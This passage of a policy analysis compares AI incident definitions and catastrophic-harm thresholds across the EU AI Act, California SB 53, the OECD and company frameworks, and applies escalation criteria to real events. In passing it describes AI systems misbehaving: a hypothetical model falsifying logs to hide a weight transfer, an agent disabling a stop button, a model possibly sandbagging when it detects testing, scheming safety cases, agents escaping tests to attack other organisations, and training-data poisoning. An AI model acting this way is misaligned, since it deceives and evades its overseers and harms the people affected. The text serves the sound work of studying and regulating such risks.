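Some entries are marked "arguably" because a leak with "no known harm" may still have harmed the company. The company still has its model, but it has lost exclusive control of a valuable asset. The OECD includes financial harm and violations of industrial property rights under harm to property, and California's law explicitly covers intangible property. A regulator who counted the company's loss could call the leak an incident on the day it happened, but one who counted only harm to outsiders would have to wait.

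The same company might therefore have to report to the EU within five days but not have to report to California at all. If the model also falsified a log to hide the transfer, California's fourth category might apply, but the company would have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified log would make no difference to the EU's five-day category. The same gap between the two approaches appears in a recent legal dispute. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was reportable under the EU Act, but that future incidents may not be.

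### Severity scales and who assigns the ratings

Most legal definitions have a single line between serious and not serious, while databases that rate severity use several levels. Many of these databases draw on the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that this taxonomy separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur later.

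MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* turns CSET's categories into a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with quantifiable criteria. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies it to about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, rating each one separately for up to ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. A 4 for privacy is not meant to equal a 4 for physical harm, so averaging an incident's ratings would make little sense. The tracker also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which has the same problem because it compares ratings across different kinds of harm.

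*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four severity levels based on how much service is lost, from brief slowdowns (low) to nationwide outages (critical). A one-hour regional outage that stopped a hospital ventilator and killed a patient could be "moderate" on this scale, although a death is enough to make an incident serious under EU law.

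Language models assign the tracker's ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a process that makes two requests to a model. In the first, the model summarises the reports and lists the harms. In the second, it rates each harm's severity using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

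Rating errors of one point can greatly distort a count of severe incidents, because milder incidents are usually more common. Suppose 1,000 incidents should be rated 3 and 100 should be rated 4. If 10% of each group are given the other group's rating, 100 incidents move up and only 10 move down. The database would then show 190 incidents at level 4, nearly twice the true number.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful check. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, then agreed on a consensus rating for each. MIT compared eight language models with the consensus, using a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

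agreement = 1 − (squared disagreement observed ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On harm severity, the two experts scored 0.31 against each other, so their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 without any changes to their instructions, so models can be about as consistent with people as people are with each other. However, the experts agreed so little that matching them is a weak test.

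The comparison also slightly favours the models. MIT compared each model with the consensus but compared the experts with each other, and a consensus should contain less random error than one person's view. If the consensus were the average of the two ratings, a third, equally reliable expert should score about 0.37 against it.

The models did worse at placing systems in the EU Act's risk tiers, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. MIT improved the instructions until the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the experts on everything. However, MIT used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions and to test them, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on new cases. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing. The risk tiers describe the type of AI system, so even perfect ratings would not show which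 events are serious incidents under Article 3(49).

### Whether a near miss counts

The case for counting near misses is that they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near misses are also more common than harmful events. If one dangerous failure in 100 causes harm, a regulator might see one harmful event in a year but about 100 near misses. One event is compatible with a long-run average from almost zero to 5.6 a year, while 100 events are compatible with an average between 81 and 122. The extra precision is useful only if the near misses and the harmful events have similar causes.

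It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. When a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal could be a near miss or a safeguard working as intended. A company that reported every blocked request could overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases.

Wei and Heim raise another objection, about the purpose of reporting. A system for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, but a system for accountability may punish them for what they report. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems with both goals are rare. This favours a confidential, voluntary channel for near misses and a compulsory one for serious harm. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

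Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but ultimately did not. The leaked weights do not fit this definition very well, since the copies may still cause harm years later. The OECD's term "hazard" fits better because it does not require a final outcome.

### How much the AI must have contributed

The definitions use different words for causation. The OECD and the EU include harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm, and the AI Incident Database only requires that an AI system be implicated.

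In the hospital example from the first section, a faulty update to an ordering agent led to wrong doses. Suppose a nurse approved each order without checking it. The agent would still have led indirectly to the injuries, so the nurse's mistake would not exclude the event from the OECD or EU definitions. Under a rule that counted only direct harm, the hospitals could blame the nurse and record no AI incident.

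The word "indirectly" can also make the OECD's definition surprisingly broad, and careful readers can disagree about what it covers. Agarwal and Nene object that the AIAAIC Repository lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, because no AI application caused the smog. But the OECD's definition includes the development of an AI system, so if the turbines powered the training of a model, the smog was arguably an indirect result of that development. Agarwal and Nene similarly doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the definition, although Perset and Aranda give copyright infringement during training as an example of harm before deployment.

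California's law excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form. If an attacker used a model to find instructions that were also on an ordinary website, the model made little difference. The exclusion is reasonable, but applying it requires judging what the attacker would have managed without the model, and investigators can rarely establish that within 15 days.

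Deadlines this short are practical only if companies can report before they are sure of the cause. act legal notes that for general-purpose models in the EU, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough when someone has died. Setting a lower standard for the first report than for the final verdict would give regulators early warning without settling who was to blame.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

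Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated failures count as one incident or several as an open problem. The answer can determine whether an event is serious. Suppose a flaw in one model lets three unconnected attackers each seriously injure 20 people. An analyst who groups the injuries by cause would count one incident with 60 victims, while one who groups them by attack would count three incidents with 20 victims each. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident", so only the first count would exceed the threshold.

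When three attacks stem from the same flaw, grouping them by cause is better for learning, because fixing the flaw would have prevented all three, but treating each attack as a separate incident is more useful to the police and the victims. The law does not specify which grouping is correct.

Some harm comes from several AI systems interacting. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Its example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement, although no single system had malfunctioned. The OECD's wording fits this case better because it refers to "one or more AI systems" and to a "series of events".

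The end of an incident can be just as unclear. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the provider has to send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company in the invented case can close the security gap in a day but cannot recall copies of the weights. If "resolved" means that the gap is closed, the final report could come while strangers are still running the model, but if it means that the danger has passed, the company might have to send updates indefinitely.

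### Whether many small harms add up

Perset and Aranda state that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one. The EU's definition refers to "an incident or malfunctioning", which is harder to apply to many separate errors. If one pricing fault overcharges a million customers by €5 each, that single malfunction has cost them €5 million and could qualify as serious harm to property. If a chatbot gives a million customers different bad advice that costs them €5 each, the total loss is the same, but it did not come from a single malfunction.

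Statistical harm is even harder to classify. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and it raises their yearly risk of a mental health emergency from 20 to 21 in 100,000. This causes 100 additional emergencies a year. But among the 2,100 users who have an emergency, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular case is less than 5%. An investigator who judged each case separately and required AI to be the probable cause would find no incidents.

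If a definition of "serious incident" lets small harms add up without limit, nearly every popular product will eventually meet it. A rule for adding them up needs a time period, a common cause and a comparison with the number that would have occurred anyway. Regular reports of total harm would suit this problem better than a duty to report each event within days, because the pattern is visible only when someone compares large groups of users.

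### One standard definition or several

The OECD's article *Name it to tame it* argues that regulators need shared terms to work together across borders. Agarwal and Nene add a practical reason: the main databases record such different information that researchers can't easily combine them. When they compared the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, neither had a field for severity. Different definitions can also give a company different duties for the same event, as with the leaked weights.

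The best argument against a single definition is that its users need different things. A regulator that can impose fines needs a narrow, predictable test, but that would exclude near misses. Researchers looking for early signs of danger need a wider test, but using it for regulation would legally require companies to report huge numbers of minor events. An early standard could also lock in current mistakes, such as the assumption that one system causes each incident.

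Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Conflicting definitions cause friction because they determine legal obligations, but a database can use several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question. The researchers propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template.

Standardising the facts in each report would give most of the benefits of a single definition without forcing everyone to use the same threshold. For the leak, those facts could include that the weights left the company and that no injury was known, along with what the model could do, whether it had deceived anyone and when engineers found the copy. The EU, California and the database maintainers could each apply their own test to the same record, and researchers could count past events again whenever a definition changed.

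## Numerical lines for catastrophic harm

Even when investigators agree on the facts of an event, they still have to decide whether the harm was large enough to be catastrophic. Some laws and company frameworks set a numerical threshold, such as a number of people harmed or a dollar amount of damage, while others use words such as "severe" without giving a figure.

### Where the lines are

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE Act amendments (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figures. The New York and Illinois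 laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

OpenAI's line is much higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government advisory body, has a severe level between the two, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

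The passages that Anterola and colleagues quote from Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain no figures. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026) refers to chemical and biological weapons with potential for "catastrophic damages" and, at its upper level, to damages far beyond those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Line | People | Money | Single incident? |
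|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes |
| UK NPSA, severe level | 101 to 1,000 dead, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact | Yes |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, catastrophic damages | No figure | No figure | Not stated |
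| Google DeepMind, severe scale | No figure | No figure | Not stated |

An incident that killed 1,000 people would meet the American state threshold and the British one but not OpenAI's. A safety framework that addressed only harm on OpenAI's scale would therefore leave out much of what the state laws define as catastrophic.

The state laws set thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, which implies about $20 million per death or serious injury. If OpenAI's threshold begins at 2,000 people or $200 billion, it implies $100 million per person, so a purely financial disaster has to be larger relative to the casualty threshold to count. The state laws do not add the two kinds of harm together, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage crosses neither threshold, although the combined harm would be $1.8 billion at $20 million per person.

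Lawmakers could have chosen other numbers. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. A California State Assembly analysis of what appears to be an earlier draft of SB 53 also gives a threshold of more than 100 people.

The laws use the line to determine which risks a large developer must address in its published safety framework and, in part, which events it must report. They do not forbid harm above the line. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but, as Anterola and colleagues point out, there is no shared limit for companies to breach.

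### Three invented events

Under the state laws, the harm must cross the numerical line and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

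Suppose that three things happen in one year:

- A supervised AI agent restarts a production line too early and seriously injures 60 factory workers.
- A chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 60 unconnected conversations, and each one leads to a death.
- An unsupervised AI agent floods a payment network with traffic for two days. Shops lose $2 billion of business, but the attack damages no equipment and steals nothing.

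| Line | Factory accident | Medicine advice | Payment attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No, because the conduct does not qualify | No, because each incident has one death | Arguable, because lost sales may not be property |
| UK NPSA | No | No | Arguable, because $2 billion is less than £2 billion |
| OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Probably not | Probably not | Impossible to say without a figure |

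The factory accident's 60 injuries are enough to meet the state laws' threshold, but a supervised agent that makes a mistake has engaged in none of the three kinds of conduct the laws cover. If the agent had disabled the stop button to keep the production line running, it would have evaded its user's control, and the accident would have met the laws' definition.

The 60 deaths from medicine advice show how much depends on the words "single incident". Even if a regulator grouped them into one incident by their shared flaw, bad advice would rarely amount to murder or assault. OpenAI has the highest line, but its definition is the broadest in this respect because it does not mention a single incident. Under that definition, 3,000 such deaths could qualify as severe harm, even if they counted as 3,000 incidents with one death each under the state laws.

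The payment attack meets the conduct requirement because it is a cyberattack without human oversight, but it is unclear whether lost business counts as property. All three laws include intangible property, which would make it easier to count a wiped database or a stolen trade secret. The earlier Californian draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have made financial losses slightly more likely to count. Anthropic's wording in the table doesn't cover the attack because it is limited to chemical and biological weapons.

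### A safety case with no line

A claim that a model cannot cause severe harm is hard to judge without a definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It did so in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

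The argument is that a misaligned model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans to cause severe harm, and that tests suggest the model lacks these abilities. Barrett and colleagues examined this argument over three months, with six reviewers who each spent about a day a week on it. They found that the safety case did not define severe harm or justify leaving out less serious harm.

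A related Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the exact threshold open. It treats the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe, excludes harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and leaves the cases in between for society to decide.

The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus, and that the company therefore has to say what scale of harm its argument covers. This is a fair demand, because a company can leave it to society to decide which harms are acceptable and still state that its argument applies to, say, more than 100 deaths. However, the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as exploratory research, in which case the missing definition would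 matter much less.

To continue, the reviewers had to set their own threshold, drawing on the RAISE Act and the NPSA level. They counted an incident as severe if it alone caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Their appendix instead gives more than 100 deaths, with no upper limit. This is surely closer to what they meant, because an incident that killed more than 1,000 people would still be severe. The payment attack would meet their threshold, but the factory accident and the medicine advice would not.

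The choice of threshold affects how well the safety case holds up. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had happened without stealth and found two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

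Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by their definition. Both would count with a threshold of $100 million, but neither would with OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. At that level, Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm would be much easier to defend. Google DeepMind never gave a number, so its argument could be weak or fairly plausible depending on the threshold used.

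### Thresholds for harm and thresholds for ability

Companies also have to decide whether a threshold refers to the harm a model would add, which Anterola and colleagues call an outcome threshold, or to what the model can do, which they call a capability threshold. The companies' wording on cyberattacks includes both kinds.

Google DeepMind uses an outcome threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's High level is a capability threshold. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which it could do by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's definition doesn't require an estimate of harm or specify a comparison with a world without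 the model.

A developer might build a model that can break into well-defended company networks on its own, but give access only to 20 vetted security teams, who use it to find and repair flaws. The model would meet OpenAI's High level because of what it can do. It would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold if the company took the restricted access into account, because the model would add little expected harm under those restrictions.

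The opposite can happen with a much weaker model. Suppose criminals make 100,000 extortion attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. A model that only helps them write more convincing messages raises the success rate to 2%. Yearly losses rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. That increase may well be severe, but the model has not automated an attack or found a flaw.

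A capability threshold is easier to test before release than an outcome threshold, because evaluators can give the model a network to attack. An outcome threshold is closer to what people care about, but evaluators have to guess how many attackers will use the model and how well defenders will respond.

Two companies can also respond differently to similar abilities because one has no threshold. In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. The model had completed the UK institute's 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had dropped the cyber category in February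 without ever defining a threshold for it.

### How to calculate expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want to compare both kinds of threshold in the same unit, and they use expected harm for this:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises by $125 million to $225 million. Either change alone would add $50 million. The remaining $25 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

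Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that reflects access to the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's public service. Restricting access lowers the factor, and publishing the model's weights can raise it above 1. With an exposure factor of 0.1, the added harm in the example would fall to $12.5 million.

Researchers estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level. These figures are very uncertain because they start from an estimate of $500 billion for yearly cyber harm without AI (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), and most other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The total also leaves out the benefit of AI to defenders.

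The conclusion about public access is more robust than the number. Even if baseline harm were only $100 billion, the model would still add about $14 billion, with the other assumptions unchanged. But the researchers had no independent measurements of how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure. Nobody has shown that any real access scheme achieves the 1.5%, so it is best read as a target for auditors.

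### A rare catastrophe and frequent small losses

Expected harm cannot replace a line for catastrophes, because it treats one enormous loss and many small ones as equivalent. Suppose that one unsupervised model has a 1% chance each year of carrying out a cyberattack that destroys $10 billion of property, and another commits 10,000 frauds a year that cost $10,000 each. The expected harm is $100 million a year in both cases.

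| | Cyberattack | Frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Loss per success | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Can one incident exceed $1 billion? | Yes | No |

Both models do things that the state laws list, since fraud is theft by false pretence. The expected losses are equal, but only the cyberattack can cross the statutory line. After ten years the frauds will have cost $1 billion in total, though no single fraud will have come close to the line. There is a 90% chance that the attack won't have happened by then, so someone who looked only at past losses would probably conclude that fraud was the only problem.

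The single-incident line reflects a reasonable concern that one $10 billion loss could overwhelm insurers and emergency services, whereas banks and courts can deal with a steady stream of frauds. But the laws set no minimum probability and instead require the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss probably meets that standard. It is much less clear that a one-in-a-million chance would, since the expected loss is only $10,000 a year.

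The estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows why a company should not rely on total harm alone. About 73% of the $68 billion in added harm they estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malicious software. If defenders eliminated all of that 73%, the total would fall to about $18 billion, but the chance of a catastrophic attack might not change. The researchers acknowledge that they compare a yearly total with a legal limit for one incident. A model that adds $68 billion of small losses therefore does not necessarily create a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

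### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

The common cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these dollar estimates. A model reaches the floor's lowest level when evaluators can distinguish its rate of completing the full 32-step network attack from zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a change in what models can do. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without help.

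The floor works for cyber because the test covers a whole attack, the best models still fail it some of the time, and outside evaluators can run it. The rules have to set a fixed token budget, since success rates rise when models can use more tokens. A model that fails all ten attempts with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

The researchers also want to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, so they would calculate a standard confidence interval for the completion rate and apply the floor only if its lower end is above zero. This safeguard fails because the lower end of that type of interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the floor would apply.

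In practice, the rule therefore requires only one completion, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of reaching the floor in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 40. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as the researchers also propose, makes results comparable, but a single success can still determine the outcome. Auditors who want more certainty could require the lower end to exceed 2%, which would take two successes in ten attempts.

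### Why biology has no minimum threshold yet

The companies' wording on biological weapons looks easier to reconcile than that on cyberattacks. At the lower level, all three refer to substantial help for people with limited expertise or resources. OpenAI's High level compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind again requires added expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's wording combines help for people with basic technical backgrounds with the potential for catastrophic damage.

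But similar wording does not specify how to measure the danger. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be confident whether a model meets the company's lower threshold. It added that many models already give "significant help" if one reads the upper threshold literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

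The formula for expected harm still applies to sophisticated biological attacks in principle, but evaluators have almost no data to put into it. For cyberattacks, they can consult records of past breaches and watch models attack test networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has measured how likely a modern one is to succeed, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but they have no record of past attacks to check them against.

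The chance of success is also harder to interpret. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply together the chances of completing each one, as in the earlier 32-step example.

Language models help most with information, while several stages depend on physical materials or practical laboratory skill. The researchers argue that better information may not matter much as long as those stages remain very difficult, which is true of the absolute risk but not of the relative increase. If AI raises the chance of success at an information stage from 40% to 80%, and the chance of completing everything else is 1 in 10,000, the overall chance stays small but doubles, from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 12,500.

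Physical barriers may also protect less than the formula suggests. If an attacker can attempt a stage in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing that stage is 27%. Laboratory automation could also weaken some barriers. Anterola and colleagues therefore regard this protection as temporary and think evaluators should monitor it.

For a floor, they want a test that the best models have not already mastered, that other organisations have validated, and that covers the whole attack. None of the existing biology tests meets all three conditions:

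| Type of test | What it shows | Why it cannot set the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Models answer nearly all of them well | It no longer separates models and covers only information |
| Virology troubleshooting | The best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts | It covers only part of an attack |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores to 1.97 times those without it | Outsiders cannot repeat the trials |

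The trials with experts come closest to measuring the whole process, although they are confined to the laboratory. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 times in advance, and its models seemed to be approaching it, with 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

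Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the floor they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, giving a range for each estimate. A simulation would combine these ranges across many scenarios. The floor would apply if the increase at the 90th percentile exceeded a limit chosen in advance, such as a doubling. This rule is cautious because only about a tenth of the scenarios would have to exceed the limit. The increase would also have to come mainly from the physical and practical stages, which lack reliable estimates.

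Leaving out a number for biology is more defensible than inventing one. The floor for cyberattacks has a basis in a completed test, even if the dollar estimates are wrong. A biology floor would rest entirely on estimates that nobody can yet check. It would also be designed for mass-casualty attacks, which are the focus of the companies' thresholds. An attack that killed 60 people could cross the state laws' line but fall far below that scale.

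## How the incident definitions perform on real events

Real events are harder to classify than invented ones, because investigators rarely have all the facts and the company that does may not want to share them. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria to ten events to decide which called for a coordinated response between countries. They also examined why the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 might miss such events. A few months later, AI agents escaped from company tests and broke into other organisations' systems, and regulators had to decide whether those laws applied.

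### Eight criteria applied in order

The researchers began with 27 features that a rule could take into account. They kept those that affected the decision, had a precedent in other fields and could be judged with the information available at the time. They dropped the attacker's intent, for example, because investigators can rarely establish it quickly. An assessor asks the eight remaining questions in this order:

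1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does it belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? The conditions include expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system evading its developer's control.
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events that should count together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
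6. Do countries need to work together to stop the harm from spreading?
7. Could any irreversible harm have consequences beyond the country affected?
8. If no harm occurred, did the event expose a poorly controlled risk that others also face?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises an international response, "alert" shares information or offers support, and "discard" means no international action.

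Because question 3 comes before any measurement of harm, the theft of a dangerous model's weights leads to escalation even if nobody has used them yet. But question 1 comes first, so an assessor who can't confirm that AI was involved may never reach the question about weapons.

### Espionage, deepfakes and an alleged ricin plot

In the first case, a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case. The most natural grounds for doing so are the severity of the attack and the number of countries targeted.

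The same case does not fit the legal definitions well. Spies usually want a system to keep running, so espionage may not meet the EU criterion of "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure. It might fall under the EU's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. None of California's four categories clearly applies, because nobody had stolen model weights, there was no known injury, and people were directing the model. California might therefore not require a report of an event that the researchers would bring to several governments.

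In the deepfake case, thousands of people acting independently used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of others without consent, including images of minors. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour. Most of these images, taken individually, would fall far below any threshold for an international response, so the result depends on question 4. Because all the images came from one model, the assessor combines them and rates their total severity, and the case escalates.

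Under EU law, each image could count as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether xAI would owe one report or thousands. California's definition would not cover the images unless they led to catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues also point out that existing severity scales do not adjust for who is harmed, although the law treats sexual deepfakes of children differently from those of adults.

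In the third case, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They had not confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, so the researchers discarded the case.

This is the least convincing of the three results. If the police later found that a chatbot had given the accused expert-level help, the case would go straight from "discard" to "escalate", even though the plot had not changed. The evidence would probably be in the chatbot company's logs, and discarding the case removes a reason to ask for them. The criteria let an assessor record how certain AI's role is, but that did not keep this case open. An alert would be a better default when AI's role is unknown and the weapon could kill many people.

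Even if the chatbot's help had been confirmed, the plot would not have been reportable as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California, because the authorities stopped it before anyone was hurt. The OECD would call it a serious hazard.

### All ten results

| Event | Result | Main facts |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage | Escalate | Critical infrastructure in several countries |
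| Mass production of sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Thousands of users of one image generator |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers could obtain about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Several providers; reported hospitalisations and deaths |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | The maintainer had rejected its code; operator and model unknown |
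| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Outside the scope if military uses are excluded |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report violent conversations | Discard | The user later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not judged a cause |
| Russian-funded influence campaign | Escalate | Generative AI mass-produced fake news articles |
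| Poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated a Russian network's narratives 33% of the time in an audit |

Some of these results depend on choices outside the framework. Gomez and colleagues do not propose excluding military systems, because countries disagree about it. A country without that exclusion would go on to ask the later questions about the targeting systems, and might well escalate the case.

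### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues found four features that can make existing rules miss events. One is the requirement for confirmed harm. A company that discovers the theft of its weights cannot see what the thieves do with them, and the eventual victims may not know which model caused the harm. The developer is often the only one who could give early warning, but it has the least incentive to do so. The researchers see this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

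The criticism fits California's definition closely, since three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. However, the law also has a reporting duty that does not depend on harm. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries could reveal a growing danger, but a quarterly summary would come too late to help anyone contain stolen weights.

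In the EU, the criticism fits the Act's definition better than the Code of Practice, whose five-day category already covers stolen weights.

Health authorities solved a similar problem by agreeing on a list in advance. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox, without first estimating how many people will die. The researchers' conditions for immediate escalation work the same way but are harder to confirm, because there is no equivalent of a laboratory smallpox test for whether an AI system has "evaded control".

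### Judging events one at a time

Rules that assess each event separately can miss harm that builds up, as in the deepfake case. Both laws make this problem more likely by referring to an incident in the singular.

EU financial regulation has a more practical rule. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), computer failures that are too small to report separately count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Because of the six-month window, a firm does not have to add up unrelated problems indefinitely.

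Gomez and colleagues would group AI events by technical causes, such as a shared model or dataset, by similar behaviour in different models, and by shared circumstances, such as the same attacker. The technical grouping is the closest to DORA and the easiest to apply. Grouping by similar behaviour is much looser, because nearly every chatbot sometimes states falsehoods and a regulator could therefore combine almost any set of errors.

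Finding a pattern also requires data from more than one company, and even that would sometimes not be enough. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

### Legal tests that nobody can measure in time

The third problem is that a company may have to apply a legal test within days when even lawyers would disagree about the result. Gomez and colleagues give as an example the part of the EU's definition that covers fundamental rights. They suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident happens and testing them on past events.

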